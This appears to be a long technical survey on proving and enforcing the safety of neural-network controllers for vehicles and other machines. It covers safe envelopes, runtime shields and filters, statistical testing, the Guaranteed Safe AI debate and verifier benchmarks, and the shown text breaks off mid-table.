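Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons. N3V found that about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe commands, some of which caused crashes in simulation. They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where N3V had found violations. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe for unlimited time, except at distances below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof took 124 seconds. The closed-loop verifier NNV took 711 seconds to prove the original network safe for 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009% of the same states. This comparison used tools from a 2022 competition. Closed-loop verifiers have become much faster since, but their guarantees still end at a time limit.

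The second case is a set of collision-avoidance networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, unlike the ones discussed earlier, which advise turns. Each has 270 ReLUs. Other researchers had already proved a safe envelope for this problem, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it. They assumed that the intruder flies level and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory. The networks are selected by the previous advisory, which gives eight scenarios:

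| Previous advisory | Result | Time for the full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 hours |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one unsafe case, the network first issues an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then switches to an instruction to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft nearly collide. The two safe results depend on level flight, since a partial search with climbing and descending intruders found violations in those cases too.

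The third case was an airship that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network flew it for 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet N3V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The gusts in training and testing were random, and the sequences that lead to a crash almost never occur by chance.

These results support using the envelope approach to find faults as well as to prove safety, but they also show its current limits. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, although each proof covered the whole input range, not just the neighbourhood of one input. The researchers report that further case studies are hard to find because few existing network controllers are safe for unlimited time.

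### Enforcing the envelope while the machine runs

If a network violates the envelope or is too large to verify, engineers can check its commands as the machine runs. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor hands control to the backup when the machine approaches an unsafe region. The backup doesn't have to do the network's job; the braking car's backup, for example, only has to brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry between the two controllers as fundamental to the design.

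The switch must come early enough for the backup to succeed. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two regions, one inside the other. The main controller works in the inner region, and the backup must take over after the machine leaves that region but before it leaves the outer one. For the braking car, a monitor that waits until the car is within its stopping distance reacts too late. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, the car could still stop in 40 metres. But if the network accelerates for one more period, the car is 34.75 metres from the line at the next update and needs 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore test the state the command would lead to. Where no formula is available, the machine can compute a short reachable set while it runs and switch if that set touches an unsafe state.

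Handing over control completely is often unnecessary. A shield removes unsafe commands and lets the network choose among the rest, while a safety filter changes an unsafe command into a safe one. The barrier condition from the car-following example in the previous section can serve as a filter. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 at the speeds in that example, the filter leaves the command unchanged at a gap of 80, but at a gap of 60 it replaces the command with gentle braking of about 0.7.

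*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives to barrier filters. One predicts the machine's motion before each command and checks that it stays safe. The other computes the largest safe set in advance and intervenes only when a command would take the machine outside it.

### One envelope, used three ways

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used a single envelope for a monitor, a shield and a proof about the network. Their car follows another car on a highway. It can count on braking at b, but the car ahead may brake at up to c, which is at least as hard. If their speeds are v and w, emergency braking keeps them apart only if the gap between them exceeds

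v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

At 30 m/s each, with b = 5 and c = 8, this is about 34 metres. The envelope adds the distance covered before the next update, as in the simpler example. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the main safety proof for one car following another.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a network in a standard highway simulator and tested it with a lead car that brakes hard. They ran 1,000 simulations from states where the envelope guarantees that a crash is avoidable.

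| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with a monitor and fallback braking | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with a shield | 0% | 16.47 |

Safety and performance improved together here because a crash ends the run and forfeits the remaining reward. The network performed so poorly because lead cars rarely brake hard in the training simulator.

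A second network, trained with frequent emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 input regions in which the network violated the envelope. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the lead car braked. The test runs alone would have given an engineer no reason to add a shield.

Verification and shielding can also be combined. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a verifier first identifies the states where it can prove the network's commands are safe, and the shield acts only in the remaining states. The robots had no safety violations, and the shield seldom intervened. How often it intervened depended less on the size of the unproved region than on how much time the robot spent there and how often it chose an unsafe action there.

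All of this assumes that the monitor receives the true state. Suppose the braking car is 50 metres from the line but its sensor reports 55. The monitor then permits an acceleration of 2 m/s², after which the car is 39.75 metres away and needs 44.1 metres to stop. If engineers can bound the sensor's error, they can subtract that bound from the measured distance, although bounding the error is difficult when the measurement comes from a camera. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), which applies a monitor of this type to driving robots, acknowledges that some guarantees are lost when sensors or actuators are faulty or the robot doesn't move as the model predicts.

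### What caution costs

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce performance, though many researchers expect it to because it prevents the network from trying some actions. Their theorem applies to a perfect filter, which changes a command only if that command could take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. They train the network with this filter and keep using it afterwards. The machine then never fails, even during training, and the best filtered controller earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe controller.

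A perfect safety filter makes every controller safe and leaves every safe controller unchanged, so the best filtered controller performs exactly as well as the best safe controller. In experiments on standard simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues observed no safety violations during filtered training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

The theorem moves the problem to the filter, whose largest safe set is hard to compute for complex machines. A smaller set is still safe, but it rules out useful actions. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² but engineers can only guarantee 4 m/s², the envelope makes it start braking from 20 m/s at least 50 metres before the line, when 40 would be enough. Training also matters, because earlier studies found that a network trained without its filter may keep proposing unsafe commands, making the machine oscillate as the filter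 repeatedly overrides it.

Shields can also make learning easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without shields in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training, while the shielded agents earned a high reward early on. They still had a few accidents because their shields allowed a small risk. In another world, where an adversary chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape reliably.

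### Dividing a long task into provable parts

Some tasks are too long or varied for a single envelope. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) divides such a task into subtasks, each with its own controller. The example is a small racing car that must not hit the walls of a track. Earlier closed-loop proofs for this car covered only a short stretch of one known track. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a proof for any track made of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right.

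Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, speeds and headings. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a limited number of steps and without touching a wall.
- Every state in any segment's exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

For the first part, Ivanov and colleagues use the Verisig verifier to produce a closed-loop proof for each kind of segment. These proofs are short, so little over-approximation error builds up. The second part only requires comparing regions for each of the 25 possible pairs. Together, the two parts cover tracks of any length, with segments in any order. The entry regions serve as an invariant, but the car only has to return to one at the end of each segment instead of at every control period.

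The car has no map of the track in advance. It detects the walls with a laser scanner that has 1,081 rays, and a sharp turn can look like a straight until the corner comes within range. A separate network predicts the type of segment and selects the controller. The proof doesn't assume that this prediction is right, so it must show that the car stays safe even when the wrong controller is briefly active.

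An algorithm finds the regions by simulating the car, proposing boxes that exclude the states from which the car crashed, and adjusting the boxes when new runs contradict them. Verisig then proves or rejects the result. The guarantee covers only these five shapes. A sixth would probably require retraining the network that recognises segments and repeating the proofs that depend on it.

### Who finds the envelope

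A braking envelope follows from school physics, but most machines have no such simple formula. An expert has usually had to find the envelope and prove it safe, which is a serious practical objection to the approach.

One answer is to compute the envelope. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachable sets to search for a region where the machine always has a command that will keep it inside, despite disturbances. It proves in dL that any such region, with those commands, guarantees safety for unlimited time. A finite computation can therefore replace the expert's insight, at least where the reachable sets are precise enough.

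AI systems can now do much of the expert's work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X checks it and reports where it fails, and the model summarises what it has learned before trying again. The five test problems included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's own automation could prove none of them, but with GPT-5 it proved all five within a limit of $24 per problem. The cooling system proof had taken a human expert three days, while the first successful batch of runs took 47 minutes and cost about $7.

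One of the proofs shows what finding an invariant involves. A forest department must keep populations of predators and prey above set minimums. It can add animals only at unpredictable times, which may be arbitrarily far apart. In the model's proof, the department tops both populations up to the equilibrium, the level at which neither changes, whenever it gets the chance. They then stay there until the next chance, however long that takes. The invariant is that each population stays between its minimum and its equilibrium level. KeYmaera X accepted the model's 49-line proof.

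Kabra and colleagues also removed some of the starting assumptions and had the system find the envelope itself. It solved four of the five problems, at a cost of $0.70 to $5.50 each, whereas an earlier tool had solved none. On the remaining problem, the cooling system, it reached its $10 limit without finding an answer.

Related work uses language models to find barrier and Lyapunov certificates. In *BarrierBench* (2025), a model proposes barrier certificates and SMT solvers check them. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a model for this task and reports that the model succeeds more often and faster than numerical methods or neural certificates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds the proof assistant Lean for conditions that SMT solvers cannot settle. Its 105 test systems included 25 with five or more state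 variables. It obtained complete proofs for 81 of the 105, compared with 57 using SMT solvers alone.

In one example, the model generated both a control law and a barrier for a system with two state variables. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions within the time limit but timed out on the last, which contained a cosine over an unbounded region. The model then wrote a Lean proof of that condition, which Lean accepted on the third attempt. In a Simplex design, the control law could serve as the backup controller, and the barrier could mark the region where that controller is safe.

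Older tools could handle only 51 of the 105 systems. They found certificates for 19 of these, and 11 of those certificates passed a check against the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues proved 40. The older tools did solve two systems that the language model could not.

If the checker is sound, a mistake by the model cannot produce a false proof in these systems, so engineers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. They still have to make sure the equations and the safety condition describe the right machine. The control laws in both papers are formulas, not trained networks, so to use such an envelope with a neural-network controller, engineers must still verify the network against it, as VerSAILLE does, or enforce it while the machine runs.

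## The case for relying on testing and statistics instead of whole-system proof

An envelope protects a machine only if its equations and safety condition are correct, and many engineers doubt that anyone can get either right for a car on an open road. They would rather run the system many times and measure how often it fails.

One argument for relying on testing and statistics is the size of the systems involved. The closed-loop proofs described so far cover machines with at most about a dozen state variables, and a driving system that turns camera images into a planned path is far larger. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such driving systems, finds that the public evidence for their safety is mostly benchmark performance and that formal verification is much less developed.

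Writing the specification is another obstacle. One line defines a safe distance in the car-following problem, but a specification for open roads would have to define mathematically what counts as a safe response to a police officer's hand signal or a ball rolling out between parked cars. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written from the standpoint of formal methods, lists modelling the environment and writing the specification among its five main challenges.

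A test on the real car needs no equations of motion. It includes the actual network, cameras and brakes, however large the system is. The engineer still has to recognise a failure, but recognising a collision is much easier than proving mathematically that none can happen.

### Three assumptions behind the proofs

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) identifies three assumptions that proofs about physical machines usually make and that real autonomous systems violate. Its example is a car that must stop before a stop sign, with an envelope much like the braking envelope in the previous section.

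1. The state of the world is available as numbers. The proof refers to the sign's position, but a real car receives an image and has to work out where the sign is.
2. The designer knows what every vehicle or person might do in each state. The model may leave their choices open, but it must include every action that can occur.
3. The designer has equations of motion that accurately predict how each action changes positions and speeds. If the brakes are weaker than the equations assume, the envelope permits commands that are unsafe.

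The second assumption is less demanding than it sounds. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues requires only a fixed limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, not a prediction of when it will brake. Such a limit is harder to find for a pedestrian at the kerb, who can step out at any moment. An envelope that allowed for this would make the car drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

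Fulton and colleagues call a purely statistical approach "intractable" because it needs an unrealistic amount of driving, and because even a slight modification means collecting the evidence again. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and a fatal Uber crash in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original.

They propose relaxing the assumptions. They built a system that plays the video game Road Runner, finds the dangerous objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, and blocks any action that a logical rule forbids. A second version learned the effects of its actions, which gave much better rules than the model they had written beforehand. They describe these experiments as exploratory, and a video game is much simpler than a road.

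### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the specification. A simple pass-or-fail result gives the search little to work with, so engineers measure how close each run came to failing. For the car that follows another car, this margin is

margin = the smallest value of (gap − 10 − 1.4v) during the run

A negative margin means that the car broke the safe distance. Runs with margins of 12 metres and 1 metre both pass, but the second is the better place to continue searching. The procedure is then an ordinary optimisation:

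1. Simulate the system from several starting states and record each margin.
2. Choose new starting states, or new behaviour for the lead car, close to the runs with the smallest margins.
3. Repeat until a margin is negative or the time runs out.

The search needs only the simulator's output, so it works on systems of any size or design. S-TaLiRo, a well-known falsification tool, accepts specifications in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

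Guiding the search for failures can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a controller fails only when each of six starting values lies in the top tenth of its range. Random sampling finds such a start about once in a million runs. A search that changes one value at a time, and keeps each change that shrinks the safety margin, might find one in a few dozen runs. This works only if the margin shrinks steadily as the values approach the failure region. If the failures lie in an isolated pocket surrounded by normal margins, those margins can't guide the search to it.

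A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the states it missed. *Testing learning-enabled cyber-physical systems with Large-Language Models* (2023) criticizes traditional software testing mainly for this lack of guarantees. A guided search also does not directly give a failure rate, because it is designed to visit dangerous states more often than normal use would.

Engineers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur on real trips, then correct for the difference by weighting each failure. Suppose ice is present on 1% of real trips but half of the simulated ones. Each failure on ice then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, makes it practical to estimate the probability of rare failures, but it requires a good estimate of how common each condition is in reality.

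### What a series of successes proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all N succeed is (1 − p)^N. When p is large, a long series of successes is very unlikely, so observing one is evidence that p is small. To get a bound with confidence 1 − β, engineers find the largest p for which the series would still have a probability of at least β:

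p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β)/N

For 10,000 successful runs and 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3, so the bound is about 0.0003. If each run is an emergency in which the lead car brakes hard, the controller could still fail as often as about once in every 3,300 such emergencies. One failure among the 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.00047.

The formula contains no term for the number of neurons, state variables or camera pixels, so a system with a billion parameters needs no more runs than the braking controller with two neurons. This is the best argument for the statistical approach, since the work a proof requires can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

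But the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate that engineers want to show. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. If each hour counts as one run, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need 342 years, and a change to the software would restart the count.

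Simulation makes 3 billion hours of testing feasible, since 10,000 simulators, each running at 100 times real speed, can complete them in about four months. However, the bound then applies to the simulated machine, so the engineers again depend on equations of motion and a model of how everyone else behaves. Testing the real machine can avoid those assumptions, but it is too slow to demonstrate this level of reliability.

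Knowledge of the system's structure can reduce the number of tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two redundant parts that fail independently, such as object detectors that use different sensors. If each fails at most once in n hours, both fail in the same hour at most once in n² hours. For a target of at most one joint failure in a billion hours, each detector may fail once in about 32,000 hours, and about 95,000 failure-free hours per detector are enough to show this. Showing that the failures are independent is the hard part, because fog may blind both detectors at once.

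### Conformal prediction

A count of successes doesn't show how close each run came to failing. Conformal prediction uses this margin. Suppose an engineer records the margins of 999 independent runs and then starts one more under the same conditions. Before any of them begins, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to turn out worst, so the probability that the new run has a smaller margin than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. If the smallest recorded margin was 3 metres, the engineer predicts that the next run's margin will be at least 3 metres.

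The argument assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The margins don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. The 1-in-1,000 figure is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, the earlier formula gives a bound of about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

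*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies this to a network that must reach a goal and avoid obstacles. Each test run gets its own random starting state and disturbances, which makes the runs independent and hence exchangeable. States from a single run would not be exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. A run scores zero only if it meets the whole specification, with a small margin around the obstacles.

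The same method can help when part of a safe envelope has not been proved safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses an unproved, learned backup controller and a learned estimate of how safe each state is. Conformal prediction first measures how wrong this estimate tends to be, and the machine switches to the backup when the estimate's lower confidence limit reaches zero. Because switching changes which states the machine visits, a second round of runs with the switching in place is needed to give a statistical guarantee for complete trajectories.

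Conformal prediction can also supply the plant model for a reachability proof. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) covers machines whose equations of motion are unknown. Its method uses data to put an interval around the predicted motion at each step, then computes reachable sets that allow for every motion within those intervals. The controller's training rewards both performance and the number of steps for which the guarantee holds. The paper tests the method in seven settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone, and reports stronger provable guarantees than the other methods tested, with high average reward.

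The number of steps matters because the chances of error add up. If each interval has a 0.001 probability of missing the true motion, the chance of any miss in 50 steps is at most the sum of those probabilities, or 5%. For 1,000 steps, the sum is 100%, so it no longer provides a useful limit.

*ScenicProver* (2025) combines statistics with proof differently, by giving components their own contracts and computing a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its contract. In one example, a drone must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor. Its controller aims for 3.2 metres, which leaves 2.2 metres for errors. The sensor error is at most 0.3 metres under rated conditions, but satellite positioning can be off by 1.5 metres when reception is poor. The rated conditions include limits on the wind, so operators need to know when the wind exceeds those limits.

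### When the tests do not match the world

A statistical bound holds only for the distribution that the test runs were drawn from. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles under the same conditions. By the formula above, the confidence in that claim is only 63%, and the bound at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles. They also point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles unrepresentative.

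If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability can be at most ten times higher, so a bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.003. But if a situation that arises in use has no chance of occurring in testing, no such factor exists. Even a situation that can occur in testing may be missing from the sample. If a kind of glare occurs in one run in 100,000, a test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it, and the controller could crash every time it occurs.

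An adversary makes the problem worse, because someone who wants the car to crash will look for the failing state and create it on purpose, however rare it is in normal traffic. A proof over a set of states covers this case because it holds for every state in the set, even the unlikely ones.

The second network that Prebet and colleagues trained completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. Those runs support a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.003 on the probability of a crash. That bound may well be correct for the situations the runs sampled, but the verifier found starting states that led to thousands of crashes.

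### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods for AI in general, called Guaranteed Safe AI. Each method has a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that provides a guarantee relative to both. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

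Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies that the models structural engineers use give estimates, not guarantees. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

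The lander is an imperfect comparison for the controllers discussed here, because a closed-loop proof includes the machine's motion, which the lander's software check left out. Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only "rough approximations" of behaviour over short periods. The point about approximation is fair, since every proof depends on a model of the plant. But the limit to short periods doesn't apply to Lyapunov functions and safe envelopes, whose guarantees have no time limit within the model.

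Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model need not be exact as long as it contains the true behaviour. For instance, a braking envelope that underestimates the brakes still protects the car. Ammann adds that a guarantee can limit the probability of failure instead of ruling it out, as the 2024 paper had already stated. Guarantees for short periods are also useful if a backup controller can always recover the machine at the end of each period.

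In the same reply, Ammann considers the proposal less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. City driving depends heavily on what individual people do, yet Ammann also lists autonomous vehicles among the current or near-future applications. The disagreement over cars is therefore about whether engineers can find limits on other people's behaviour that always hold and still let the car make progress.

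Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights of a model with a few billion parameters are impossible to reason about, and that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware", asked for a demonstration, and objected that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee holds only if the world model matches reality, which a monitor can check. Fulton and colleagues had recommended such checks for the same reason.

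Advocates of proof largely accept the argument about weights, at least for very large models. Ammann mostly agrees and wants guarantees about the formal world model instead. Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, calls proofs about the learned component a "nonstarter" in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) and treats verified software as one layer of defence among several. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise recommends verifying selected components and interfaces and using testing and runtime checks for the rest. However, existing tools can already handle proofs about controllers with a few hundred neurons.

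Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. The results Kabra and colleagues obtained with GPT-5 only partly fit that prediction. The system found most of the safe envelopes itself, but people still supplied the equations of motion and the definition of safety.

The largest test of the proposal, the Safeguarded AI programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has meanwhile changed direction. Dalrymple, who led the programme at first, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and build a broader set of verification tools. It had originally focused on controlling physical systems, but the leading candidate for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

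*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out the programme's revised plan, which moves £18 million from training AI systems to building tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposes learned certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, as a promising alternative. The programme plans to attempt physical control systems later, as the tools mature, and is due to end in late 2027.

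## Is the size limit in the solvers or in the problem?

There could be two reasons for Ammann's doubt about proving that a network keeps a power grid stable. Today's verifiers may be too weak for a network and plant of that size, in which case better ones would help. Or the problem may get harder so quickly with size that no verifier could handle it. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, somewhat supports the second explanation. Competition results mostly support the first, at least for networks on their own.

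### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input, within given limits, whose output breaks a given condition. NP-complete means that a "yes" answer is easy to check and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Here, anyone who knows which neurons are on can check a "yes" by using a linear program to find the violating input.

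The proof of the second part translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems built this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One hidden layer is enough:

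- For the clause above, one neuron computes ReLU(b − a − c). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause holds.
- For each variable, two neurons compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ adds these up, so the condition y₂ ≤ 0 rules out values that are neither true nor false.

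An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses takes only 700 neurons. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete with a single hidden layer.

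Proving safety is the harder part. Unless the problem classes NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of safety for even a better search method to find.

None of this shows how common such networks are. The 2025 competition included 100 translated formulas with up to 100 variables, which allows up to 2^100 combinations of true and false. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA settled all 100, PyRAT settled 59, and NNV settled 18. So even networks built to encode a hard problem can be easy for a good solver, because most of the formulas people generate at this size are not the worst ones. A trained controller is not built to encode a logic puzzle, but nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to verify.

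### The limit on bounding neurons one at a time

A different theoretical limit applies to the fast verifiers. Bound propagation encloses each ReLU separately, which loses information that no choice of slopes can recover. The small braking controller, y = p − q with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), shows this. Its true maximum is 0.5, but the best bound without splitting was 0.75. At x = 0.5, the enclosure of p permits 0.75 and the enclosure of q permits 0, and a verifier that treats the neurons separately cannot rule out that combination.

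Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method of this kind could give for a range of image classifiers. These bounds were not much better than those from the faster methods already in use, so improving the slopes alone could tighten the bounds only a little.

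Splitting removes the error but can take exponential time. Suppose a network adds up k copies of the braking controller, each with its own input, and the property is that the total never exceeds 0.5k. Each unsplit copy adds 0.25 too much to the bound, and each split copy can offset at most 0.5 of this excess, when it isn't braking. The verifier must therefore split at least a third of the copies before it can prove the property in any case, so it needs at least 2^(k/3) cases, or about 10^30 for 300 copies.

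A verifier that treats p and q together can prove the same property easily. The constraint p − q ≤ 0.5 holds for every x, and 300 such constraints are enough to prove the property without any splits, so the exponential growth in this example came entirely from the method.

Recent verifiers exploit this with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that can link several neurons and remove impossible combinations of their values. Kaulen and colleagues list them among the techniques in α,β-CROWN. A relaxation that covered all the neurons jointly would be exact, but it may need exponentially many inequalities. Cutting planes cannot always work either, because a small, quickly computed set of them that always gave the exact answer could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

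### What changes in a closed loop

With no time limit, the question can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that a network of saturating neurons whose outputs return as its inputs can carry out any computation that a computer can. A saturating neuron has the same shape as the braking controller, so it can be built from two ReLUs. A plant that stores the network's outputs until the next period can return them as inputs. Deciding whether this system ever reaches an unsafe state is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable.

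A time limit removes this obstacle for simple plants. If the plant is linear and the controller uses ReLUs, 50 control periods unroll into one large ReLU network, and the question is NP-complete again. This argument doesn't apply to plants whose equations contain sines or products of variables, such as most vehicles.

The undecidability proof also relies on storing unlimited memory in the digits of a single number, which no real machine could do. And it only rules out an algorithm that works for every loop. The Lyapunov functions and safe envelopes in earlier sections give guarantees without a time limit for particular machines where someone found the right function.

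### How far network verifiers have moved

The collision-avoidance networks give the cleanest measure of progress, because neither the networks nor the properties have changed since 2017. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems, and three tools solved all of them.

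In that year's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. All but one of the 124 it did not settle came from three sets of image classifiers. The table shows its results on six sets of problems. The VGG-16 and vision transformer problems were outside the main track.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
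| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here. VGG-16, the largest network, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the verifier settled every problem about it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, whereas the transformer problems change every pixel slightly. The last three sets also exclude images that a basic bound could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

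A better test would keep the function fixed and change only the way the network computes it. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, does this by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones. For instance, a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. So does the expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

but both of its neurons may be on or off. The rewritten network gives the same output for every input and satisfies exactly the same properties. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 problems and PyRAT settled 77. Some of the difficulty thus lies in how a network represents its function, and a solver that recognised the redundant neurons could remove it.

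The competition's main track grew to 3,373 problems in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. It now included the transformers and VGG-16, so its totals are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

Ladner and colleagues also report a warning from the field of certified training, where Konstantin Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, and those runs took about 35 days of computing in total. For small changes to the CIFAR-10 images, widening the network raised the share of runs that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3%. For changes four times as large, 1.3% of runs timed out at either width. A wider network can therefore be harder to verify, but how much harder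 depends on the training and the property.

### Solved problems and wrong verdicts

The share of problems solved means little if some of the proofs are wrong. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results under two rules, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but narrowly failed to on another. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property exactly when replayed. The second rule allowed a discrepancy of one millionth.

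| Tool | Wrong or unsupported verdicts, strict rule | With small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
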